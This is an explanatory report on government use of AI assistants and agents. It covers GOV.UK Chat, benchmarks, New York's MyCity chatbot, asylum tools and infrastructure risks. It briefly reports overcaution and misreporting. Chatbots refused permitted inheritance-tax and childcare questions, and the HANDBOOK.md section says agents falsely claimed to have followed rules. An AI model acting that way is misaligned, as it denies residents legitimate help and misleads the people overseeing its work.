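Ofqual's formula could use only what was in its tables of past results. A language-model assistant is more flexible, because an agency can give it new pages of guidance. According to *GOV.UK Chat*, an archived British government page, the developers chose retrieval because GOV.UK changes so often that fetching current pages gives better answers than training a model further on the guidance. Such an assistant has more trouble when a person's circumstances are covered on a page it did not fetch, or on no page at all.

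### One question, step by step

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British body that publishes tax guidance, tested GOV.UK Chat in May 2026. One question was whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to give back "my heating payment". Britain pays older people a winter fuel payment and reclaims it from anyone whose total taxable income is over £35,000. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot confidently answered no. That is right for a pensioner with no other income, but wrong for one whose other taxable income brings the total above £35,000.

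The system first rejects any text that contains something formatted like a phone number, an email address or a card number. According to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a language model then sorts the remaining messages into types, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that guidance can answer, and the type determines how the system responds. The pensioner's question passes easily, but she hasn't mentioned whether she has other income. If she also earns £3,000 from a part-time job, her income is £36,000 and she has to repay the money. The system can ask a clarifying question when the original is ambiguous, but hers doesn't look ambiguous. An experienced clerk would ask about other income because they already know the rule, whereas the system sorts the question before it has fetched the rule.

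The system next retrieves passages relevant to the question. According to a technical record published in October 2025 by Britain's technology department, DSIT, it searched about 100,000 of the more than 700,000 pages on GOV.UK. Those 100,000 pages were split by heading into roughly 700,000 passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same to the question, and the search fetches the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. This is how "heating payment" can lead to a page that only uses the words "Winter Fuel Payment". A second ranking then favours more current pages and more suitable types of document.

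A chatbot that looks for passages similar in meaning to a question may still retrieve the wrong one. Britain also makes Cold Weather Payments, and Scotland has its own Pension Age Winter Heating Payment, so several pages resemble a question about help with winter heating. The right page may also be missing from the collection. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes that GOV.UK Chat does not use the manuals of HMRC, the tax authority. HMRC works through unusual cases in detail in those manuals.

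GOV.UK's chatbot is less likely to give outdated guidance than general web assistants, because GOV.UK's publishing system sends it a new copy of a page whenever an editor changes it. General web assistants don't receive these updates. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Broome, 2026) gives an example from Britain's Department for Business and Trade. Someone who asked Google what it costs to set up a charity got an AI overview that gave a fee of £13 online or £40 by post. Since February 2026, the fee for incorporating a company has been £100 online and £124 by post.

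In the generation step, the language model receives the question, the fetched passages and an instruction to answer only from them. The model tends to leave out conditions at this step. When the consumer group Which? asked about tax on rental income, the chatbot correctly replied that the first £1,000 is tax-free, but did not mention that a landlord has to choose between this allowance and deducting her actual expenses. A landlord with £12,000 in rent and £4,000 in expenses should declare a profit of £8,000, but if she relied on the answer and deducted both, she would declare £7,000. The answer also left out new digital reporting rules for landlords with an income above £50,000. When Which? asked about those rules directly, it got a detailed reply with the right thresholds and dates, so the guidance was in the collection but the chatbot had not included it in its first answer.

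Another language model then checks the draft for tone, quality and anything that amounts to advice, and the user gets only drafts that pass. One of the developers' criteria is groundedness, meaning that an answer strictly follows the passages the system fetched. A check for groundedness can catch an invented fee but not a missing passage, so an answer may pass and still be wrong for the person who asked. The checks can also block too much. The consumer group Which? asked several times, in different words, how to reduce inheritance tax and got a refusal each time, although GOV.UK has pages on which gifts are exempt.

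In the last step, the chatbot answers, answers in part or abstains. The best reply to the pensioner would have been "no, provided your total taxable income is under £35,000". The chatbot suggested checking this and linked to the right page, but only after a sentence that sounded final. No official reads the answer before she does. Which? explains that if she relies on a wrong answer, she still owes the money and may face a penalty. HMRC can sometimes be bound by its own bad advice, but that is unlikely here because the app repeatedly warns users to check the guidance.

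### What GOV.UK Chat's 90% means

GOV.UK Chat had two public pilots, one on the web with 10,136 users and one in the app, where 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks. Most of the questions came from the web pilot. The Government Digital Service reports that accuracy has risen from 76% at its earliest benchmark to 90%, which it attributes to its own improvements and better underlying models. Subject experts and automated tools count an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published guidance, so many of the answers marked inaccurate were correct but incomplete.

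The system answers 88% of in-scope questions, which are those that government guidance covers, and takes 10.7 seconds on average. If the 90% applies only to questions it answered, the share of in-scope questions that get an accurate answer is

0.88 × 0.90 = 0.79

The service doesn't say whether the 90% is a share of all questions or only of those answered. It is probably a share of those answered, because the service says it assesses answers, and if unanswered questions had counted as inaccurate, accuracy on the same set of questions could not have exceeded 88%. So of 100 people with an in-scope question, probably about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get one that falls short and 12 get none.

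Answers that fall short matter more than missing answers, since someone who gets no answer at least knows to look elsewhere. The GOV.UK app had 563,000 registered users when the chatbot opened to all of them (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). If one in ten of them asked a single in-scope question, and 9% of the answers fell short, about 5,000 people would get an inadequate answer.

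LITRG found accuracy below 90% in its own tests, which covered only tax and used a much smaller sample. Some answers were good. Asked whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return, the chatbot correctly gave the threshold as £10,000 and added that other factors could still require one. But when LITRG asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, the chatbot said no, although British tax law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value. Someone who bought a second home for £150,000 and gives it away when it is worth £250,000 may therefore owe tax on a gain of £100,000, despite receiving no money for the house.

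Tax specialists tend to think of questions whose obvious answer is wrong, so the chatbot should score lower on their tests than on the public's questions. But tax is among the subjects people ask the chatbot about most, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026), and an average over all topics can hide poor performance on one of them. It would also help to know how often people go wrong when they read the guidance themselves or ring a helpline. The Government Digital Service did not make that comparison, though it did compare its chatbot with consumer AI assistants, which scored lower on questions about government.

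### Models without the guidance

Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, tested how well language models answer such questions using only what they learned in training. They downloaded 2,781 GOV.UK pages and used a language model to write questions and reference answers from them. After cleaning, they had 22,066 pairs. Each question is asked by an invented person with an age, an income and a region, and is worded like a post on a forum such as Reddit.

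To score an answer, an automated judge splits it into single claims and checks each one against the facts in the reference answer. Let s be the share of claims that the reference supports. Let c be coverage, the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, with a maximum of 1. Then

score = 2sc / (s + c)

If the reference has eight facts and the model makes ten claims, seven of them supported, then s is 0.70 (7/10), c is 0.875 (7/8) and the score is 0.78. The score falls when the model adds unsupported claims or leaves out facts.

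The 11 models averaged between 0.75 and 0.87 without sample answers to imitate. Most answers scored higher than that, but a minority were very bad. ChatGPT 5.2, for example, had a median score of 0.96 but a mean of only 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.33. The real distribution may well look something like 15% of answers scoring zero and the rest scoring 0.95, which would give a mean of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.34. Users can't tell from a run of good answers whether the next one will be bad.

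The models almost never declined to answer. The highest abstention rate was under 2%, and several models were close to zero. Their answers were also far longer than GOV.UK's. Of six models that gave shorter answers after seeing three examples, five also scored lower.

The scores may overrate wordy models. Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the highest average, made about 17 more claims per answer than the reference did. If a typical reference contains ten facts, a score of 0.87 requires those facts to support at least 21 of the answer's 27 claims. This suggests that the answers were very repetitive or the judge was lenient. The judge was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, although its verdicts agreed well with people's in a sample of 100 outputs. The tested models are also out of date, since most of the companies have released stronger ones.

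Newer models still have these problems. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026 and graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, but others presented an old figure or policy as current, or gave the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to the whole country.

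### Guessing or declining

An agency choosing a model also needs to know how often the model guesses, instead of declining, when it can't answer correctly. Suppose two models can each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If the first answers 60% of the other 20 wrongly and declines the rest, people get 12 wrong answers and 8 refusals. If the second answers only 5% of them wrongly, people get one wrong answer and 19 refusals. A model that guesses more could still give fewer wrong answers overall if it can answer many more questions correctly. So the agency should test a model both on questions its guidance answers and on questions it doesn't.

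The Open Data Institute, whose researchers led the CitizenQuery work, argues that in this field "no advice is better than bad advice". That is true for the pensioner if she reaches someone on a helpline. If she gives up and misses a deadline, the refusal may harm her as much as a wrong answer would have.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in September 2023 and later extended it to general city services. Reporters who tested it in 2024 found that it gave unlawful advice. It told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and shops they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city added disclaimers, improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions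 the chatbot would take.

That narrowing may have led to the opposite fault. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes a city analysis in which the chatbot failed to answer 23 of 48 questions it should have answered, including one about how to apply for childcare. When the auditors asked about putting out a restaurant's rubbish, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again in the same words. A question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" got no useful answer, but one about a "5 year old kid" did. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The auditors point out that this is hardest on people with learning disabilities and people whose first language isn't English.

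City officials replied that generative AI is not always consistent. That is fair, since the technology usually picks each word partly at random, but two restaurant owners who ask the same question are entitled to the same answer.

The city also maintained that the chatbot was consistently more than 95% accurate. It had divided by the number of prompts it had recorded, not the number of questions people had asked, and had left out answers it classed as having "room for improvement". Using all the questions asked, the auditors calculated rates between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. In July and August, people asked more than 2,200 questions but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported this as 71% dissatisfaction, while the city reported it as complaints about roughly 2% of all responses. Neither figure is a good estimate of dissatisfaction, because annoyed users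 are more likely to rate an answer and most satisfied users don't.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget cuts. By February 4 the city had taken it down.

### Assistants for asylum caseworkers

When the assistant's user is an official rather than a member of the public, someone with training can catch its mistakes. Britain's Home Office tested two such tools in 2024. One searches policy documents about asylum seekers' countries of origin, and the other summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more.

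The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that caseworkers with an AI search tool spent 37 minutes less per case on policy research than a comparison group. They reported that the tool gave them enough information for 82% of their queries. AI summaries saved 23 minutes per case. Reviewers who sampled the decisions found that their quality was about the same with and without the tools.

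In the pilot, however, technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot measured the effect of summaries that experts had filtered. The summariser went to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026, and specialists checked only 0.3% of its summaries between April and July, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. If the tool still made mistakes at the pilot's rate, about one in eleven summaries would now reach a caseworker with an error or a gap. Open Rights Group reports that the error rate in the samples was higher. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but its figures come from ministers' replies to members of Parliament and from freedom-of-information requests.

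HMRC's child benefit checks changed in a similar way between pilot and rollout. Asylum caseworkers still have the full transcript, but they save time by not having to reread all of it.

### How errors add up over many steps

An agent's errors matter more because each step builds on the one before. Suppose an agent has to find a resident's record, check her address, fill in a form and so on through 20 steps, and that it gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the chance of a correct result is

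0.99²⁰ = 0.82

If an agent had a 99% chance of succeeding at each step, independent of the others, it would complete 37% of 100-step tasks without an error. To get 99% of 20-step tasks right, it would need to succeed at 99.95% of its steps.

The formula underestimates an agent's chance of success if the agent can notice and repair its mistakes. For example, a form that rejects an impossible date lets the agent correct it. If the agent repairs four out of five errors, the rate of lasting errors falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and the chance of a correct result over 20 steps rises to 96%. A small improvement in recovery can therefore raise the chance of success more than a small improvement in the accuracy of each step. *FIRE* (2026) describes an experiment in which developers turned an agent's past failures into rules for later attempts. On seven tasks with three attempts each, one model's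 successes rose from 7 to 19 out of 21, and another's from 11 to 19. With only seven tasks, some of this improvement could be due to chance.

An agent needs some sign of an error to recover from it, and often there is none. If it opens the wrong person's record at step two of a 20-step task, the remaining 18 steps can run smoothly and all be wrong. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tests this using τ-bench, a simulation in which an agent serves the customers of a shop or an airline under written rules. The researchers added a second customer who matched the same search, but the search tool returned only one record. Two of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, made changes to the wrong customer's account. More reasoning helped little because nothing in the data the models received pointed to a second person. The mistake disappeared when the researchers made the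 tool return every match. Many people in a population register share a name, so an agency that connects an agent to an old search tool could soon encounter the same problem.

### The same task, several times

A single successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts from the chance that it succeeds every time, which is what a public service needs. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recounts an early result from τ-bench in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on every one of eight attempts.

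If every task had had the same 61% chance of success on each attempt, the model would have completed only about 2% of them eight times in a row, rather than 25%. So it must have succeeded reliably on some tasks and rarely on others. A resident whose application goes wrong can try again if failures are random, but if they depend on the case, her application will probably fail again for the same reason, and so will the applications of everyone in her situation.

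Newer agents show the same pattern. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes analytical tasks in which the agent must decide whether to go ahead, take a different route or stop. On the tasks that called for a different route, 11 of 13 agents did not get a single one right in all three attempts, and the best managed only 11%. GPT-6 Astra did better on tasks where the right decision was to stop, and it got each of those either right all three times or wrong all three times. Running an agent three times and taking the majority answer would do little to correct cases that it gets wrong every time.

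Government work also involves long written rules. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) gives agents company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages and tasks that span email, files and other services, and it marks them down for doing anything the handbook forbids. In July 2026 the best agent passed 36.2% of its trials, and most leading ones passed fewer than 25%. The agents skipped required checks, lost details during long tasks and reported that they had followed the rules when they had not. They also let recent requests override the handbook. In a government office, this could mean giving an insistent applicant an exception the rules don't allow. Software won't necessarily prevent this, because a system may technically permit an action that the policy prohibits, as *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) points out.

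The newest models may already exceed those pass rates. But even a much better agent would make some mistakes, and a resident who gets a wrong decision may not realise it is wrong.

### Agents that need to ask

An agent facing an unfamiliar case should often ask someone. *Read and Ignore* (2026) put agents into simulated public services, with records modelled on real administrative cycles, and left them to direct their own work. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent's output stated that it needed an instruction. Because the simulation had no way to contact a user, the researchers had to record these runs as inaction. In a real office, the lack of a way to ask would leave cases untouched, and the designer would be at fault rather than the model. How often each model behaved in a given way also varied with the wording of its instructions and from one run to the next, so a ranking of models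 from such a test would be of little use.

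## Dependence on shared data centres, software and suppliers

An AI system can also fail because something it relies on has stopped working, even if its answers have not got worse. Agencies share much of the equipment and software that these systems rely on, and rent much of it from companies, so a single fault can stop many services at once.

### What has to work for one decision

Suppose an official deciding a disability benefit claim uses an AI tool to summarise the medical evidence. She signs in through an identity service, which confirms who she is and which files she may open. Her request travels over the agency's network to the database that holds the claim. The tool runs in a cloud region, a group of data centres in one area where a company such as Amazon or Microsoft rents out computing. It sends the evidence to a model provider, whose computers return a summary.

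If the identity service, the network, the database, the cloud region or the model provider fails, she gets no summary. If only the model provider fails, she can still read the evidence herself, which is slower, but she can't decide the claim at all without the database.

Assume that each of the five parts is available 99.9% of the time and that they fail independently. The share of time in which all five work is

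0.999⁵ = 0.995

A year has 8,760 hours, so a single part at 99.9% is down for about 8.8 hours a year, and the whole chain for about 44 if the parts fail independently. The total would be only a few minutes longer if no two failures ever overlapped, and it would fall to 8.8 hours if all five parts always failed together. Shared causes of failure therefore reduce a chain's total downtime, but they are harmful when an agency is counting on one part to replace another.

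A 99.9% uptime target in a contract also offers less protection than it appears to. A cloud company that misses the target usually owes the agency a credit on its bill, which does not help a claimant whose deadline passed during the outage.

### Why a second supplier may not help

An agency worried about its model provider could add a second one. If each provider is down 0.1% of the time and their outages are independent, both are down together for 0.001 × 0.001 of the year, or about 32 seconds. The other four parts of the chain are no more reliable than before, so the official still loses about 35 hours a year, down from 44.

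The 32 seconds also depends entirely on independence. Engineers who assess nuclear plants allow for this with a number called the beta factor, the share of a part's failures that have a cause in common with its backup. Writing q for the share of time each supplier is down and β for the beta factor, the share of time without either is roughly

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

| Share of downtime with a common cause (β) | Time without either model, per year |
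|---|---|
| 0% | 32 seconds |
| 10% | 53 minutes |
| 50% | 4.4 hours |
| 100% | 8.8 hours |

Even if only a tenth of the downtime has a common cause, the agency loses both models for about a hundred times as long as the simple calculation predicts. Model providers don't publish beta factors, so an agency would have to estimate one from past incidents and what it can learn about where each supplier's computers are.

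An agency can easily give its AI systems a common cause of failure by accident. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, offers models from several developers, but an agency that uses two of them through Bedrock depends on Amazon's cloud for both. In 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each took 30% to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, so two suppliers chosen at random have a fair chance of relying on the same cloud company.

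### The fire in Daejeon

South Korea runs many government systems from a few state-owned data centres. On September 26, 2025, lithium-ion batteries caught fire at the centre in Daejeon while workers were moving them. The fire destroyed 96 systems, and the operator, the National Information Resources Service, shut down the rest to protect them. The government first counted 647 stopped systems, then raised the count to 709 about two weeks later, because the software that held the full inventory had also been offline.

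The shutdown hit the government's main online portal, the digital identity card and the post office's banking service. The national crematorium booking system was also down, so bereaved families had to contact crematoria one by one. These were not AI failures, but any AI tool that used the digital identity card to sign people in and took its records from Daejeon would have lost both at once, even though a system diagram would have shown them as separate parts.

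The worst data loss was in G-Drive, a storage service for officials' working documents. It held 858 terabytes and had no copy outside the building, which the government attributed to its size. The Ministry of Personnel Management was affected most because it had required staff to keep their work there.

Copies of data held elsewhere did not restore the other services quickly, because the services also needed servers to run on. The government had to set up new equipment for the destroyed systems, much of it at another state centre in Daegu. Two weeks after the fire, fewer than a third of the 709 systems were working. Most were back by mid-November, and the last returned at the end of December. After an earlier outage, officials had said they could restore the Daejeon centre's services within three hours even if a disaster destroyed the centre.

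### Three cloud outages in autumn 2025

Spreading a service over several buildings would have helped in Daejeon. Software faults can still disrupt a service set up this way, as three outages at large cloud companies showed within a month.

On October 20, 2025, Amazon's cloud region in Northern Virginia had problems for about 15 hours. Amazon traced them to the software that maintains the internet address of DynamoDB, a database many other Amazon services use. For reliability, Amazon had installed three copies of the program that updates the address, each in a separate group of data centres. One copy fell behind and wrote an old set of addresses over a newer one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the database with no address.

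Engineers restored the database's address in about three hours. By then, other systems were so far out of sync that customers had trouble starting new virtual machines for most of the day. Britain's HMRC was among the organisations affected, although Amazon also has a region in London. Amazon said during the outage that some functions it offers worldwide, such as changes to user permissions, depended on its Virginia region. A service that keeps its data in Britain may therefore still depend on a data centre in the United States.

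Nine days later, a faulty configuration change disrupted Azure Front Door, the Microsoft service that directs internet traffic to customers' websites. A check that should have blocked the change failed because of a software defect. The disruption affected customers worldwide for over eight hours, so a second Microsoft region would not have helped those whose traffic passed through Front Door. The Scottish Parliament suspended business that afternoon because its electronic voting system wasn't working, and the BBC reported that a senior source there linked the fault to Microsoft's outage.

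On November 18, a database change at Cloudflare, a company that filters and speeds up traffic for a large share of the world's websites, roughly doubled the length of a file used to detect bots. Cloudflare sent the file to its machines, and the software that read it crashed. Most traffic recovered in about three hours. The sites that failed included those of ChatGPT and Claude, which come from competing developers and use separate models. An office whose staff used ChatGPT in the browser and kept Claude as a backup would have lost both.

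An agency can also depend on shared software installed on its own computers. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, and the US Social Security Administration closed its local offices to the public for the day. Using a different cloud provider would not have helped, because the affected computers could not start.

These companies' data centres are still probably more reliable than what most agencies could run themselves. Local server rooms also fail, but the news rarely covers it. When a shared data centre fails, many services go down at once, so people who can't file a tax return online may find that their bank's website is down as well.

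### The attack on Britain's benefits department

An agency may also switch off its own services. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) detected a cyber-attack on the night of Thursday, November 26, 2026. The next morning, DWP (2026) announced that it had taken some online services offline as a precaution and was investigating with the National Cyber Security Centre. CBS News' *Cyberattack hits U.K. work and pensions department, some systems still offline* reports that on Saturday the department confirmed an attempt to gain unauthorised access to its systems but gave no details of the source. The incident was an attack on digital services, not a failure of an AI model.

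The shutdown affected many benefits and services. Citizens Advice's *If you’ve been affected by the DWP cyber attack* lists Universal Credit, the State Pension, Pension Credit, Carer's Allowance, two benefits for people who are out of work or ill, and three for disabled people. It also lists Tell Us Once, which people use to report a death. Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026) reports that 8.4 million Universal Credit claimants could not reach their online journals, where they report changes and message staff.

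Universal Credit came back online on December 2, six days after the attack, while pensions and Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, stayed offline, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*, a page that compares news coverage. The next day, Peters (2026) reported in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* that the department had warned claimants access might come and go at first. Six days is 144 hours, more than three times the yearly downtime of the five-part chain. An outage that long limits a service to at most 98.4% availability for the year, even with no other downtime.

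Payments continued, at about 2.5 million a day. Most people do not need to log in to be paid, because the department gets employees' earnings from the tax authority's payroll records. Self-employed people are an exception, since they must report their earnings every month. According to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), the department asked them to bring their figures to a jobcentre or had a case manager telephone them. The minister described the shutdown as part of a rehearsed plan.

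New claimants were in a weaker position. Citizens Advice explains that they could later ask to have most claims backdated to the day they first tried to claim, but not claims for the three disability benefits. They could still claim those by phone, and the department had put on extra staff, but a disabled person who couldn't get through may have lost money permanently. The department promised not to cut anyone's benefit for missing an appointment or a report because of the attack.

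The telephone and jobcentre procedures worked because the department still had people who could record a claimant's earnings and get them into the payment process. If an AI agent had taken over that job, it might have needed the systems that were offline.

### When the supplier changes or withdraws the model

A rented model can cause trouble even when every data centre is running, because the supplier decides which versions to offer and on what terms.

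Developers retire old versions of their models, partly to free computing power for new ones. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it was ending access to Codex, its model for writing code. It kept access open for researchers after they complained that they could no longer reproduce their results. Longer notice has since become normal, and Anthropic's policy promises at least 60 days for its public models. Sixty days is still short for an agency that needs experts to grade a new set of answers. Public bodies seldom publish what happened when they replaced a retired model, so there is little evidence of how often the change harms a service.

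Replacing a model can improve a system, as it seems to have done for GOV.UK Chat, but the old test results then apply to a model that is no longer in use.

Suppliers may also change a model without changing its name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton objected that this did not show a loss of ability, since the newer version had mostly added formatting marks around the code. They were right, but a change in formatting may still make an agency's software fail. A program that expects a bare date, for example, may reject "The date is 4 May". Agencies can avoid such changes by asking for a fixed, dated version, but only until the supplier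 retires it.

A supplier may also go out of business. In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched "Ed", a chatbot for pupils and parents, under a contract worth up to $6 million. The company that built it, AllHere, put most of its staff on unpaid leave about three months later, and the district switched the chatbot off. The district had already paid about $3 million.

In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop its limits on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Reuters reported that the State Department moved its internal chatbot, StateChat, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was then almost a year old. A federal judge temporarily blocked the order in March. The department had a substitute ready, so its staff kept the chatbot, but the model behind it changed for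 political reasons unrelated to how well the old one worked.

Foreign governments have less influence over such decisions. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped providing services to the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

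Finally, suppliers limit how many tokens, or fragments of words, each customer may process per minute, even when the model is working normally. If an agency's limit is one million tokens and each question, with the passages of guidance fetched for it, takes 10,000, its assistant can handle 100 questions a minute. If 300 people a minute ask something on the day of a tax deadline, two-thirds of them have to wait or get an error message. The supplier can still truthfully report 100% availability for that day. An agency can pay to reserve more capacity, but it has to know its peak demand in advance, and for a new benefit it has no record of past peaks.

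### Who knows which services use which model

After the Daejeon fire, the South Korean government took two weeks to work out which systems it had lost. Britain might face a similar problem if a supplier withdrew a model. A minister told Parliament in November 2026 that the government does not centrally track which models departments use.

Departments have to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. They were still adding records in February 2026 as part of a phased introduction, according to an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). An earlier answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), describes the recorded systems as a mixture of in-house and commercial ones. But a tool that only drafts internal emails may fall outside the requirement, even if thousands of officials rely on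 it every day.

Individual departments may know more. In an answer published by UK Parliament on November 26, 2026, the day of the cyber-attack, the Department for Work and Pensions said that it uses no open-weight models from developers based in China. In another answer published by UK Parliament earlier that month, it said that AI suppliers must provide security evidence before it buys from them and that its checks continue throughout the contract. Such checks can show whether one supplier is secure, but not whether six departments' different suppliers all use the same cloud region. Someone has to combine the departments' lists to find that out.

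### Running one's own model

An agency can avoid some of these risks by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It can keep the same version on its own servers for as long as it likes, even if a supplier goes bankrupt or governments quarrel. France's digital directorate, DINUM, runs open-weight models for other public bodies through a shared service called Albert API.

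The effect on availability could well be negative. Suppose the official's agency replaces its model provider, at 99.9%, with its own servers, which a small team keeps running 99.5% of the time. The whole chain is then available for

0.999⁴ × 0.995 = 0.991

of the year, which means about 79 hours of downtime instead of 44. The agency also has to buy enough computing power for its busiest day. If one server can answer 10 questions a minute, the tax deadline in the earlier example requires 30 servers, most of which would have nothing to do in an ordinary week. A shared service such as the French one spreads that cost, but then a fault in it affects every ministry that uses it. The Daejeon data centre belonged to the state, and that did not protect it.

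An agency that runs its own model also has fewer models to choose from. The most capable ones are available only for rent, and several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and some governments will not use them. A weaker model makes more mistakes, so the agency may gain control over its system but give citizens worse answers.

An agency can instead run an open-weight model on rented cloud servers. This protects it from the developer retiring the model or making unannounced changes to it, and the agency can usually move the model to another cloud. It is still exposed to outages in the cloud region it uses.

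For most agencies, renting the main model seems better, because a specialist can run it more reliably and the agency gets improvements without buying hardware. The case for a fixed version is stronger where the same input should get the same treatment all year, as when a model sorts grant applications. An open-weight model on the agency's own machines may be a better backup than a second rented model, even if it is less capable and fails more often, because its failures have few causes in common with the main supplier's. In the earlier calculation, a backup that is down 0.5% of the time but shares no causes of failure with the main model leaves the agency with no working model for about three minutes a year, compared with 53 minutes for a 99.9% backup that shares a tenth of those causes. The agency would still have to test the backup on real cases before an outage.

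## Electricity, cooling and limits on computing capacity

A second supplier, or a model on the agency's own machines, still needs electricity and cooling. One chatbot answer uses very little of either, but the largest data centres each draw as much power as a city. A heatwave or a power line fault can affect every service running in a data centre at once.

### The energy in one answer

A language model reads the question and any attached passages, then writes its answer one token at a time. Writing takes more energy per token than reading, because the model can process the whole question together but has to run again for each new token. The supplier also keeps spare machines switched on and has to cool the building. Roughly,

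energy per answer = (tokens read × energy per token read) + (tokens written × energy per token written) + idle machines + cooling and power supply

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates, includes one analyst's figures of 390 watt-hours (Wh) per million tokens read and 1,950 Wh per million written. The analyst derived these rates from other published estimates and did not measure them. At those rates, a 300-token answer to a short question takes about 0.6 Wh, and reading 10,000 tokens of retrieved guidance adds 3.9 Wh. A government assistant that looks up official pages may therefore use most of its energy on reading.

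Only one estimate in the database, from Google, fully counts idle machines. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) metered the computers behind Google's Gemini assistant. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh. Of this, the AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the processors and memory around them 0.06 Wh, and cooling and power conversion 0.02 Wh. Idle machines, which Google keeps ready for surges in demand and breakdowns, used another 0.02 Wh, about a tenth of the total. Counting only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres would have given 0.10 Wh.

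Google published the median, 0.24 Wh, because a small number of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy. The average is therefore probably higher, and an agency needs the average to estimate its total. If the average were 0.24 Wh, 10 million answers a day would use 2.4 megawatt-hours, or an average of 0.1 megawatts (MW) over 24 hours. The table repeats the calculation for heavier tasks.

| Task | Energy per task | Average power at 10 million a day | Basis |
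|---|---|---|---|
| Median text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 0.1 MW | Google's measurement |
| Answer about a long document | 2.9 Wh | 1.2 MW | Published estimates |
| Answer with extended reasoning | 4.7 Wh | 2.0 MW | Mostly one modelling study |
| Heavier answer | 10 Wh | 4.2 MW | Assumption |
| Task delegated to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 62.5 MW | One analyst's own logs |

The 10 Wh figure is no more than plausible. It lies within Bahi's range of 1.1 to 34 Wh for a reasoning answer. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites an estimate of 33.8 Wh for a GPT-5 prompt with 10,000 input tokens, 1,500 output tokens and a high level of reasoning.

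There is even less evidence on agents, whose energy use *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) calls "largely unexplored". The 150 Wh figure is for programming and has a range of 60 to 290 Wh. An agent that issues a residency certificate should need far fewer steps than one that writes code. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) measured three agent designs on software tasks, which used 1.2, 3.1 and 6.4 times as much energy as the same models without an agent. If those ratios also applied to a 2.9 Wh answer, an agent would use between 3.5 and 18 Wh.

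Most public services also handle far fewer than ten million answers a day. At 2.9 watt-hours each, the roughly 15,000 questions that GOV.UK Chat received before its official launch would have taken about 44 kilowatt-hours, less than a 2-kilowatt heater uses in a day.

### A small share of a very large demand

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that this will roughly double to 950 by 2030. Data centres accounted for about 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours the world consumed in 2025, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. The consultancy Gartner has a lower figure for 2025, 447 terawatt-hours, and expects 565 in 2026, with AI servers using 31% of that.

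The growth is concentrated in a few places. In the United States, data centres contributed around half of the rise in electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

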